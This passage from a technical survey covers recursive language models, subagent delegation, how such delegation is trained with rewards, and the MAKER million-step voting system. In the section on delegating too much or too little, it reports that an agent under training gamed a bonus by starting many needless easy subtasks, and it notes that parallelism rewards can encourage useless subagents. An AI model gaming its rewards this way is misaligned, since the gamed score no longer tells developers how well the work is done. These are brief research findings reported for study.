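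Their own method runs eight programs for each question and takes the most common answer. It then uses the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning to choose among the runs that gave that answer. As the formulas are written, this last step can change the answer only if there is a tie, so the voting probably accounts for most of the method's gains. Without sub-calls, the method raised GPT-5's CodeQA score to 74.1. The eight programs run in parallel and take about as long as one RLM, but they use much more computation.

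### Deeper recursion and running time

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested depths 1 and 2 with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. In one of the tests, S-NIAH, the model must find a single number hidden in a long irrelevant text. The table shows the scores.

| Test | Model | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 85 | 70 |
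| S-NIAH | Kimi K2 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Depth 2 never beat depth 1, but with a single run of 20 questions per test, most of the differences between the two could be chance. DeepSeek's fall from 85 to 70 on S-NIAH is a difference of only three questions. Its zero on OOLONG is misleading because the model had found answers but explained them at length instead of using the required format, so the rise to 42.1 doesn't show that recursion improved its reasoning. Kimi K2's loss of more than 26 points at depth 1 is harder to dismiss. The OOLONG inputs were at most 65,536 tokens, half the length in the original experiment, and may have been short enough for a strong model to read directly.

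The running times differ by much more than chance would explain. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the hidden number by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, so the extra time didn't come from processing more text. Wang attributes it to sub-calls that ran one after another and kept checking answers the system already had. In one OOLONG run, DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes this way and then gave its answer in the wrong format.

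In another failure, a sub-call gave an answer that was not based on the input. Asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, DeepSeek at depth 2 listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. The wording may have contributed, because the question asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", apparently a blank that the test program failed to fill in. But DeepSeek answered every question correctly when it read the text directly.

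These results show that a system should not use recursion for every input, but they don't contradict the gains on OOLONG-Pairs, which Wang didn't test. In an RLM, the root decides whether to recurse, and its prompt strongly encourages it to make sub-calls.

### Taking control of the loop

Several teams have kept the idea of storing the input outside the context but taken the loop away from the model. Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, object that nothing guarantees an RLM will stop, and that nobody can work out its cost in advance. Their system, λ-RLM, builds each program from a small set of tested operations, such as splitting a text, applying a model to each part and merging the results. If it divides the text into k parts at each of d levels, the number of model calls is

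N = kᵈ + 1

where the extra call identifies the kind of task. For an input of 131,072 tokens, halved until each piece has 8,192, d is 4 and the system makes 17 calls. The root can't decide to check everything five more times.

Roy and colleagues report that λ-RLM was roughly three to four times as fast as an ordinary RLM on average, and more accurate in 29 of 36 comparisons. The accuracy figures may be unreliable, because the paper's OOLONG scores for the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, 44.0 alone and 56.5 as an RLM, are the same as scores that Zhang and colleagues published for GPT-5. The argument about guarantees doesn't depend on these numbers. The ordinary RLM still won half of the comparisons that used the strongest models, most often on CodeQA, where fixed operations are a disadvantage because it helps to explore the files in an unplanned order.

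*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) makes a similar trade. The model requests an operation on every item in a list, and the controller runs the loop. With Claude Opus 4.6, the LCM coding agent beat Claude Code on OOLONG at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens. This shows that a fixed loop can work well, but because Claude Code is not an RLM, the comparison doesn't measure what the model loses by not writing the loop itself.

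### Calling whole agents

Other systems go further than RLMs by letting a program start full agents, each with its own files and tools. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this on 199 OOLONG questions with up to 4 million tokens of input. A parent agent writes a script that starts many subagents in parallel, and these can start their own, down to three levels by default. With GPT-5, the system scored 81.4%. The paper compares this with GPT-5's scores in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (2026), which were 59.2% alone, 64.4% as an RLM and 71.8% in the coding agent Codex.

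Lumer and colleagues credit the lead over RLMs to the subagents' tools. But they describe an RLM as unable to run code, although running code is central to the original design. Either the RLM version that scored 64.4% was unusual or the description is wrong, and either way the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. They also didn't measure the cost of running so many agents.

Commercial coding agents now offer this kind of splitting. *Spine* notes that Codex can start child sessions and Claude Code can call subagents from a program. Newer models still delegate work needlessly. In one task from *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents use subagents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the work to four subagents and ran them one after another. This took 63 steps, while a single agent needed 25.

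It is also uncertain how well RLMs suit agents whose context fills up gradually as they work. *Context Language Models* (2026) compares ways of managing context, including an RLM, using Qwen3.6-27B with a 32,000-token limit. On the research questions of BrowseComp-Plus, summarizing the history as Codex does scored highest among the existing methods, at about 53%. In the original experiments, RLMs clearly beat repeated summarizing on a version of the same test, but there the system received all the documents at once and could search them with code.

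Zhang and colleagues think many of the root's mistakes come from using models not trained for this role. A small model they fine-tuned on examples of RLM runs made fewer mistakes and finished faster.

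## Models trained to call themselves

Most of the systems described so far put a recursive program around a model that was not trained to delegate. Such a model has only its prompt as a guide to when to make a call, and it can misjudge how many calls to make. In the last section, Qwen3-Coder made far too many sub-calls, while GPT-5.2 apparently made too few on mathematics problems.

Giving an untrained model the option to delegate may achieve little. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with and without the option to start copies of itself in two text games. TextCraft-Synth is a harder version of TextCraft with invented items, and TextWorld-Sync requires several agents to coordinate in a shared world. The option raised the success rate from 23.1% to 26.4% in the first game and from 13.0% to 16.8% in the second. The difference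 was much larger with training. Trained recursive agents reached 68.9% and 51.9%, while the best agents trained to work alone reached 33.1% and 39.3%.

Training can teach a model when to call itself, what to put in the call and what to send back. For instance, an agent that needs 12 planks has to decide whether to craft them itself or delegate the task to a copy. If it delegates, it has to ask for 12 planks, not just "planks", and the copy has to report how many it made.

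### Re-Tuning: practising on smaller problems

Early work taught models these skills for problems with a known pattern. In *Re-Tuning*, Pasewark, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two LLaMA models (trained them further on new examples) to solve a problem by calling themselves on a smaller version of it. To add 1,234 and 5,678, the model first asks for 234 + 678. The controller opens a new context for this sum, where the model asks for 34 + 78. In the context for that sum, it asks for 4 + 8. The answers come back in reverse order: 12, 112, 912 and finally 6,912.

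A program generated the training examples. Some showed the model how to write a call to itself, some how to solve the smallest case, and some how to use a returned answer. This is same-form splitting, as in the list reversal of Decomposed Prompting. People still chose the pattern, but the model learned it in training instead of reading it in a prompt.

The models were trained to add numbers of up to 15 digits. A comparison model that wrote all its working in one transcript got every longer sum wrong, and one that wrote only the answer failed completely beyond about 20 digits. With Re-Tuning, accuracy stayed above 90% until the numbers reached about 40 digits, and was still close to 50% at 60 digits.

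Most errors on long sums were in the calls, where the model had to copy out nearly the whole problem each time and sometimes got a digit wrong. Every chain of calls ends in a short sum, but randomly chosen numbers are mostly long, so Pasewark and colleagues added extra short sums to the training examples. Without them, accuracy on 50-digit sums fell from 69% to zero.

### RLM-Qwen3-8B: learning from a larger model

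Zhang and colleagues, who introduced recursive language models (RLMs), also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write the root's code. They first had the much larger Qwen3-Coder act as the root on long-document tasks, with Qwen3-8B answering its sub-calls. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 filtered records of these runs.

The resulting model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, scored a median of 28% higher (in relative terms) than the original Qwen3-8B in the same scaffold across CodeQA, BrowseComp+, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. It also ran more than three times as fast. Its training tasks came from a different collection, so it had learned something general about working as a root.

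The researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on the root's part of the work. Writing code to split up a text was new to the model, but it could already answer sub-calls, which are much like any other question. The method takes little compute, but the small model can also pick up its teacher's bad habits, so it matters which of the teacher's runs it trains on.

### What recursion makes possible in principle

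*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, from March 2026, examines how much a model could gain if it called itself perfectly. In the paper's setup, a controller keeps a stack of contexts, and the model reads only the top one. When the model writes a call, the controller puts a new context on top for the subtask. When the model returns an answer, the controller adds the answer to the context below and discards the top context, including the reasoning that led to the answer.

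One of the paper's examples is about five scientists who may or may not join a project. The question is whether all these conditions can hold:

1. Alice joins or Carol does not.
2. Alice does not join or Carol does.
3. Alice joins or Carol does.
4. Alice does not join or Carol does not.
5. Carol does not join or Eve does not.

The model tries one decision at a time, with the original problem repeated in every context. A full search could go like this:

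| Step | Contexts, from bottom to top | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | whole problem | tries Alice joining |
| 2 | whole problem; Alice in | adds Carol, because of condition 2 |
| 3 | whole problem; Alice in; Alice and Carol in | finds condition 4 broken and returns "no" |
| 4 | whole problem; Alice in | returns "no" |
| 5 | whole problem | tries Alice staying out |
| 6 | whole problem; Alice out | adds Carol, because of condition 3 |
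| 7 | whole problem; Alice out; Alice out and Carol in | finds condition 1 broken and returns "no" |
| 8 | whole problem; Alice out | returns "no" |
| 9 | whole problem | answers that there is no solution |

With 30 people to decide about, a search might have to try more than a billion combinations, but the stack would never hold more than 31 contexts, each containing little more than the problem and the decisions so far.

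The theorem makes a stronger claim of this kind. Let n be the length of the input and S(n) the length of the longest context, which must be at least n. Then

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with contexts of length O(S(n)), meaning S(n) up to a constant factor. The two infinity signs mean that the recursion depth and the total amount of text are unlimited. A model that writes everything in a single context of this length can solve problems that take about S(n) steps, but none that take much more than S(n)².

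The proof uses a Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. The machine's internal state after step t depends only on its state and the symbol being read after step t − 1, so the model makes a call to find each. To find what is in a particular cell after step t, the model makes a call to find where the machine was one step earlier. If the machine was at a different cell, this cell has not changed, so the model makes another call to find what it contained at the earlier step. Otherwise, the model works out what the machine wrote. Every chain of calls ends at step 0, where the input gives the answer.

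Each context has to hold only the input, a few short answers, the step number, and the cell number. A number up to a million fits in 20 binary digits, so a context can refer to any point in a million-step computation without containing the other steps.

The theorem shows that a suitable split exists, but not that a model will find it. In the proof, the machine's rules are built into the model, and every call is correct. The split in the proof would also be too slow to use. Each further step at least doubles the number of calls needed to find the machine's state, so 100 steps would take more than 10³⁰ calls. Saving earlier answers would avoid most of this repetition, but the basic model has no place to save them. The recursion may also need as many levels as the machine has steps. With a fixed number of levels, a recursive model can do no more than one that regularly summarizes a single transcript.

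Nor does the theorem explain how RLMs handle very long documents, since its contexts must be long enough to hold the input.

The paper shows that models can learn such a search from examples. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on puzzles like the one about the scientists solved 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, though its training included no hard puzzles. Guessing would score 50%. Among larger models that were only prompted, the best scored 52.9% on the hard puzzles, but these models had not been trained on this kind of search.

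A second experiment, on a tiny Go board, gave three identical small networks the same training on the same searches, with each network using a different format. The networks then predicted every step of longer searches, with the correct earlier text supplied. The recursive network got the whole search right 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the network that kept one growing transcript and 5.6% for the one that erased finished parts.

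### Why seeing less can help a model learn

The same research group later tested whether separate contexts help a model learn the right method, beyond keeping its inputs short. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small network to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. In this example, doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which is kept as 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One copy learned from the full transcript of each calculation, while the other saw only the context of the current subproblem.

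They expected little difference on familiar kinds of expression. A standard result in learning theory says that if a rule takes k bits to describe and a learner picks the shortest rule that fits m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

A model that reads the full transcript can imitate the recursive rule by ignoring everything outside the current subproblem. Yang and colleagues proved that this makes the rule longer by at most roughly a constant factor. If the rule is twice as long, about twice as much data is enough to learn it. In the experiment, the recursive model needed fewer examples to do well, but the full-transcript model matched it with more examples.

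The difference appeared when calculations were longer than any in training:

| Length compared with the longest in training | Current subproblem only | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| more than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Picking a digit at random would be right about 10% of the time, so the full-transcript model eventually did no better than guessing. The recursive model also became less accurate on the longest calculations, because some of its individual contexts were longer than those in training.

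Yang and colleagues think the full transcript gives a model misleading shortcuts. For example, an inner result might happen to equal the final answer throughout training, so the model can copy it instead of doing the calculation. They tested this by planting six such patterns and then breaking them. The full-transcript model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and most of its answers matched the shortcut. The recursive model scored at least 86%.

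The researchers designed every shortcut to be invisible to the recursive model, so this test doesn't show how common such patterns are in ordinary data. A misleading pattern inside a subproblem could still cause it to make mistakes. The argument also holds only if a subproblem's context contains everything relevant, which wasn't true of the hotel search because it had no information about the missing flight from Peoria. The guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training, though they may have been parts of different tasks.

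### Giving credit to parents and children

In these experiments, researchers supplied examples of good splits. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries tasks itself, and training makes the choices that earned high scores more likely. The model can therefore discover its own way to split a task, but researchers have to decide how much credit each call deserves.

The obvious method, giving every call the score of the whole task, rewards a call that contributed nothing whenever the others succeed, as *General learned delegation by clones* (2026) points out. It also penalizes a good call if its parent misuses the answer.

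*Recursive Agent Optimization* describes a method, RAO, that scores each call separately. The reward for a call X is

R(X) = s(X) + λ × (average of s over X's children)

where s is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with values in between for partial credit. The number λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. The training then subtracts the average reward of the top-level call in other attempts at the same task.

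Suppose λ is 0.4 and an agent starts four children. Three succeed, but the agent fails to combine their results. Its reward is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. If the other attempts average 0.5, its result counts as −0.2. The three successful children, which have no children of their own, count as +0.5 each, and the unsuccessful one counts as −0.5. Training therefore encourages the successful children's work even though the whole task failed.

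RAO also gives each level of the tree the same total weight, since a tree can have far more children than parents. After a short training run on TextCraft-Synth, the complete method succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 75% without the weighting, 79% when every call got the top-level reward, and 61% with both changes.

The main experiments compared recursive agents with single agents that had the same starting model and also learned by reinforcement:

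| Test | Single agent | Recursive agent | Speed of recursive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, hard, short contexts | 0% | 88% | – |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard, long contexts | 20% | 88% | 2.5 times as fast |
| OOLONG-Real, average score | 0.203 | 0.320 | 14 times slower |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 18 times slower |

The speeds cover only tasks on which both agents had some success. OOLONG-Real has questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and DeepDive has research questions that need a chain of web searches. Crafting several ingredients at once saved time, but each search in DeepDive usually had to wait for the previous one. The 16-point gain on DeepDive is only eight of 50 test questions, so it could be chance. The gain on hard crafting tasks is much more convincing, especially since training included only medium ones.

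These crafting tasks also divide naturally into smaller versions of themselves. The paper notes that its experiments mostly involve this kind of splitting and leaves tasks that mix retrieval, checking and writing to future work. So even a trained recursive agent may not solve the problem that WriteHERE's task types address.

Other methods divide the credit differently. Two systems from 2025, Context-Folding and AsyncThink, trained both parents and children, but with only one level of subtasks. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 as the main agent while an older version of the model did the subtasks. *From Delegation to Coordination* argues that this keeps the two roles from adapting to each other. In its method, another model judges each child's report. The team's result never causes training to penalize a report judged helpful or reward one judged harmful. If the judge is unsure, training scores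 the child by the team's result.

### Delegating too much or too little

A model that rarely delegates gets little practice at it, so it may never learn the benefits during training. The bonus in RAO is meant to help with this, but its design matters. When the bonus depended on the number of successful children instead of their success rate, the agent increased its bonus by starting many easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training slowed down, and success on the actual tasks collapsed after about 40 steps.

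Kimi K2.5's training carried a similar risk because it rewarded running subagents in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that such a reward can encourage a main agent to start subagents that do nothing useful. Kimi's training also rewarded finished subtasks, and gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero so that only the result of the whole task counted.

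Running many subagents at once doesn't necessarily save much time either. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time this way than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with only a moderate number.

The opposite failure appeared briefly in the OOLONG-Real training, between about steps 40 and 80, when the top-level agent started filling its own context by printing the entire input into it. It then relearned to divide the text among children. The mistake hurt performance enough for training to correct it, but if a model can get a fair score alone, training may do little to push it toward delegating.

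### Teaching a model to judge its subtasks

RAO requires a way to tell whether each subtask succeeded. In the crafting game, a program can check. In the other tests, GPT-5-mini judged success, which becomes expensive when a tree contains many calls.

Lyu and colleagues trained the model to do much of this judging itself. In their method, SERA, a parent writes weighted criteria before it starts a child, so it can't adjust them to fit the result. The same model scores the child's work afterwards. For the planks, "has 12 planks" might have a weight of 0.7 and "has not used up other materials" a weight of 0.3. A child that meets the first criterion fully and the second halfway scores 0.85. A child that doesn't complete its subtask scores zero.

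An untrained model writes unreliable criteria. Using them as rewards raised success 3.3 points above RAO's on TextCraft-Synth but left it 0.8 points below on TextWorld-Sync. To improve the criteria, the researchers had the model try the same subtask several times, got an outside verdict on each attempt, and rewarded criteria that ranked the successes above the failures. This added another 2.6 points on TextCraft-Synth and 9.2 on TextWorld-Sync, where the complete method also needed only about a quarter as many calls to the outside judge as RAO.

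SERA separately rewards the decision to split. If the whole task succeeds, a call gets credit for the share of the tree's undivided subtasks that lie below it. This reward improved results by 4.8 points on TextWorld-Sync but did not help on TextCraft-Synth. The reward is a crude measure of a good split because a call could increase its share by dividing its own subtask more than necessary.

With both rewards, SERA reached 74.3% and 65.1%, compared with RAO's 68.9% and 51.9%. The trained model could also choose between two attempts at each subtask about as well as the outside model Kimi K3. This suggests that training can improve a model's judgment of its own success, which was the weak point of ADaPT. But choosing this way raised the average by only 2.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. The experiments covered only one small model and two artificial games, and the training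 still depended on outside verdicts.

### Using a learned split on new tasks

Training a model to delegate will be expensive if it has to practise every kind of task at full length. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that an RLM can avoid much of this expense. Even if a long task is unlike anything in training, each model call still gets a short, familiar input when the root splits the task well.

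Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. OOLONG inputs, for example, grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. A model that read the whole input often scored higher on the short versions but improved less on the long ones. When the model ran as a recursive language model (RLM), with only the root trained, it improved on both at about the same rate. The root had often learned a program that worked for any length.

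Sub-calls were necessary on OOLONG, where a model has to interpret each entry, but not on tasks that ordinary code could solve, such as following links in a graph. On those tasks, an agent that wrote code without sub-calls also handled longer inputs well. The RLM could also transfer a method to another subject. For example, training it to find texts with a similar writing style helped it find similar mathematics problems.

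The benefits were smaller on eight harder sets of tasks that needed different kinds of splitting. Training on the short tasks raised the average score by 7.0 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 2.4 for the stronger Qwen3.8-27B. The weaker model had partly learned to avoid delegating, as the share of its runs with any sub-calls fell from 49.5% to 35.8%.

Zhang and colleagues then made practice tasks for each of the eight sets. Claude Opus 5.5 looked at separate examples from the set, worked out a program that could solve them, and invented tasks with different content that the same program would solve. For three of the sets, sub-calls returned prepared answers, so the root could practise delegating without running them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, mainly on about 8,000 root transcripts produced with a hint about the right program, and called the result RLM-27B. They also tried reinforcement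 learning on the invented tasks, without the hints.

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Average score | Runs with sub-calls | Turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.1 | 43.2% | 18.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, short tasks | 48.5 | 42.4% | 16.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, invented tasks | 52.9 | 45.2% | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuning, invented tasks (RLM-27B) | 58.5 | 97.4% | 6.5 |

Only the fine-tuned model delegated in almost every run. Reinforcement learning on the invented tasks also improved the scores but hardly changed how often the model delegated. The model therefore learned the more efficient way of working from examples based on another model's plan, rather than discovering it by itself. The invented tasks were designed around these eight sets, so the gain on unrelated work could be smaller.

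### Handing on the rest of a chain

The last experiment tested whether a model could learn to call a whole copy of its own scaffold. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and joined them at random into chains of four. The model had to solve each task to receive the next and got at most two attempts at each.

RLM-27B completed 55.2% of the four-task chains at one attempt per task. It would have completed about 90% if its success on each task were independent of the others. By default it did all four tasks in one root transcript, so the later tasks came after a long record of unrelated work.

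A better method is to solve the first task and then start a new RLM for the rest. The new RLM solves the second task and passes the remaining two to another, and so on, which gives each task a fresh context. The researchers fine-tuned RLM-27B on synthetic examples of this pattern, and it then completed 77.5% of the chains. Telling it to pass on the remaining tasks, without the extra training, lowered its score to 47.2%.

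The same training didn't help the original Qwen3.8-27B, whose score fell from 19.3% to 9.9%. That model solved the individual tasks only 57.7% of the time, and passing the rest of a chain to copies is useless if they can't solve the tasks. The chains were also easier than most real work in one respect, because the next task arrived only after a correct answer and the model never had to judge whether it was ready to move on.

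## The cost of splitting: MAKER's million steps and tests on equal budgets

An on-demand system such as ADaPT pays for its first attempt whether or not the attempt works. Let E be the average cost of attempting the whole task, C the cost of splitting it and doing the parts, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. Splitting straight away costs C. Trying first costs

E + (1 − p)C

because the system still has to split the task whenever the attempt fails. This is less than C only if

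E < pC

If an attempt takes 20 model calls and splitting takes 50, trying first saves calls on average only when the executor's chance of success, p, is above 0.4. Trying first takes an average of 35 calls with an executor that succeeds 70% of the time and 60 with one that succeeds 20% of the time, compared with 50 for splitting straight away.

This assumes that the executor recognizes its failures, that a failed attempt leaves nothing to clean up, and that easy and hard tasks take the same number of calls to split. In practice, the tasks that an executor can do directly probably have parts that need fewer calls. The system has to split the hard tasks under either policy, so trying first saves only the calls for splitting the easy ones. If splitting an easy task takes 30 calls instead of 50, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

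Recursive splitting can lead to many failed attempts. Suppose a task has eight pieces that the executor can complete, and the planner always splits in two. The executor may fail at the whole task, at both halves and at all four quarters, for a total of seven failures. If each failure uses 20 calls and each piece takes 5, the failures use 140 calls and the successful attempts use 40. Splitting into more parts at a time reduces the number of possible failures. With 64 pieces, two-way splitting can lead to 63 failed attempts, while four-way splitting can lead to only 21.

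### MAKER: one step per call

For a task with a million pieces, trying first at every level could mean about a million failed attempts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that instead splits the whole task in advance into a long chain of single steps. It uses no recursion and never attempts anything larger than one step.

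MAKER was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

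The textbook solution is recursive. It moves the top 19 disks out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the 19 back on top of it. MAKER's prompt gives a simpler rule for choosing each move. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the smallest disk moves one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Each call receives this rule, the last move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the new position, and the controller passes both to the next call. The context therefore stays as short as it was at the first step.

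### Voting until one answer leads by k

Even a very small error rate would ruin a chain this long, and MAKER has no outside check on each move. Instead, the controller asks the model the same question repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, a step is settled if the first three replies are identical. If one reply differs, the leading answer needs four votes.

The controller discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning has often gone wrong in such replies. In one such reply, the model treated a disk with another on top of it as free to move. It found three legal moves where the rule allowed only one, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of space.

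The chance that the right answer wins has a simple formula. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same is true of every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

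1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)

Now suppose each agent does m of the task's s steps, so that each vote is for a sequence of m moves. The sequence is right with probability pᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues assume that its main rival has one wrong move, which has probability (1−p)pᵐ⁻¹. The second probability divided by the first is still (1−p)/p, so the chance of winning each vote is unchanged. The system has to win s/m votes, and the whole task succeeds with probability

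(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s/m)

With k = 1 and m = 1, this reduces to pˢ, the formula for a chain of unchecked steps. For the 20-disk puzzle with one step per agent, it gives these success rates:

| Required lead (k) | Average votes per step | Success if p = 0.99 | Success if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | about 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | about 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

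At p = 0.99, raising the required lead k from 3 to 4 makes the run about a third more expensive but increases its chance of success from 34% to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so k = 6 would be enough for a billion steps at the same error rate.

### Why larger pieces cost more

By this formula, larger pieces actually improve the chance of success for a given k, because there are fewer votes to win. The problem is their cost. Each vote moves the right answer ahead by 2p − 1 on average, so a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. But when a reply contains m moves, it often matches neither the right sequence nor its main rival. It matches one of them with probability

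pᵐ + (1−p)pᵐ⁻¹ = pᵐ⁻¹

If one step costs c, a reply costs cm, and the system needs 1/pᵐ⁻¹ replies for each useful vote. Over s/m subtasks, the total cost is approximately

csk / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1))

The cost of a reply grows in proportion to m, while the number of subtasks shrinks in proportion, so the two cancel and m remains only in the exponent. At p = 0.99, if k stays the same, giving each agent ten steps instead of one raises the total cost by 9%. With a hundred steps the cost is 2.7 times as high, and with a thousand it is about 23,000 times as high.

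This exponential growth depends on how MAKER checks its work. Replies count as agreeing only if they match exactly, and long sequences rarely do. An agent that could test its result, or correct a mistake partway through, wouldn't need exact matches. The formula is a good argument for splitting a task into small pieces when agreement between replies is the only check, but it doesn't show that every system should split as finely as possible.

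### The run with 20 disks

Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on a sample of steps and used the formulas to project the cost of a full run. GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models, although GPT-4.1-nano cost less per token and the reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes. They ran the puzzle with k = 3 and discarded replies longer than 750 tokens.

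The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. This took more than three million model calls, since every step needed at least three votes. Voting settled nearly all the steps within the first few rounds.

One step took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in many replies the model read one list backwards, mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and made an illegal move. Some of these replies put the moved disk at one end of the list and some at the other, so the votes for the illegal move were split between different answers.

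This step shows the formula's main weakness, which is that it treats all steps as equally hard and all errors as independent. On 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1-mini never made a mistake on the same step in two separate runs. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding long and malformed replies reduced these shared errors, and that reduction mattered more than the small improvement in the average error rate.

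Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers are the same, voting picks the right answer 23% of the time with k = 3 and 8% with k = 6. Errors in the *LEAD* puzzles cluster on a few hard steps, so MAKER would be much more likely to fail on them than the average error rate suggests.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats MAKER as an example of a general design in which small subtasks and cross-checks keep errors from building up over a long chain. But it describes the similarity as only structural. Its theory concerns checks that are certain to be sound, while MAKER relies on repeated random samples.

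### Finding the split

MAKER's result is about carrying out a plan, since people supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Everything a call needed to know fitted in a short prompt. Meyerson and colleagues chose a puzzle that a few lines of ordinary code can solve because they wanted to separate reliable execution from what they call insight, such as finding a strategy. In most of the tasks in the earlier sections, such as planning a trip or writing a report, much of the difficulty is in finding a good split.

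In an appendix, they describe a more general version that finds its own splits and does use recursion:

1. The system samples several ways to split the problem into two simpler ones, each with a rule for combining the two answers.
2. Other model calls vote for the best split.
3. The same procedure solves each half.
4. The system samples several combined answers, and further calls vote for one of them.

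The method stops splitting when it reaches a depth limit or when the chosen proposal doesn't contain a usable split. It then samples several direct answers and votes on them. With k = 3, it samples five candidates at every stage, so each split requires five proposals and five combined answers, as well as the votes.

The tests involved multiplying two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, with GPT-4.1-mini in every role and a depth limit of 5. As k rose, the system's score reached 100% on the five-digit problems and 95% on the six-digit ones.

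Multiplication is a favourable case because models have seen many explanations of how to break it up, and a split is easy to judge. Meyerson and colleagues list what a broader version would have to handle: an unknown number of steps, steps of different kinds and difficulty, and answers that mean the same thing but don't match exactly. The recursive version uses a model to judge the candidates, so it again depends on models recognizing good work.

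The experiment compares the recursive system with a single agent's ordinary score, but the single agent might also have improved with as many samples and a vote. Comparisons in earlier sections often have the same problem, because a system that splits tasks usually makes more calls than the one it is tested against.

### Planners and workers with the same number of thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, fixed the number of tokens each system could use for reasoning. They tested the systems on FRAMES and on the MuSiQue questions that require four linked facts, and the models answered from memory without searching. The single agent could use the whole budget on one answer. In the sequential system, a planner listed the steps, workers did them in order with equal shares of the budget, and an aggregator wrote the answer.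 In the parallel system, workers did independent subtasks at the same time.

The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential steps | Parallel subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 |
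| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 |

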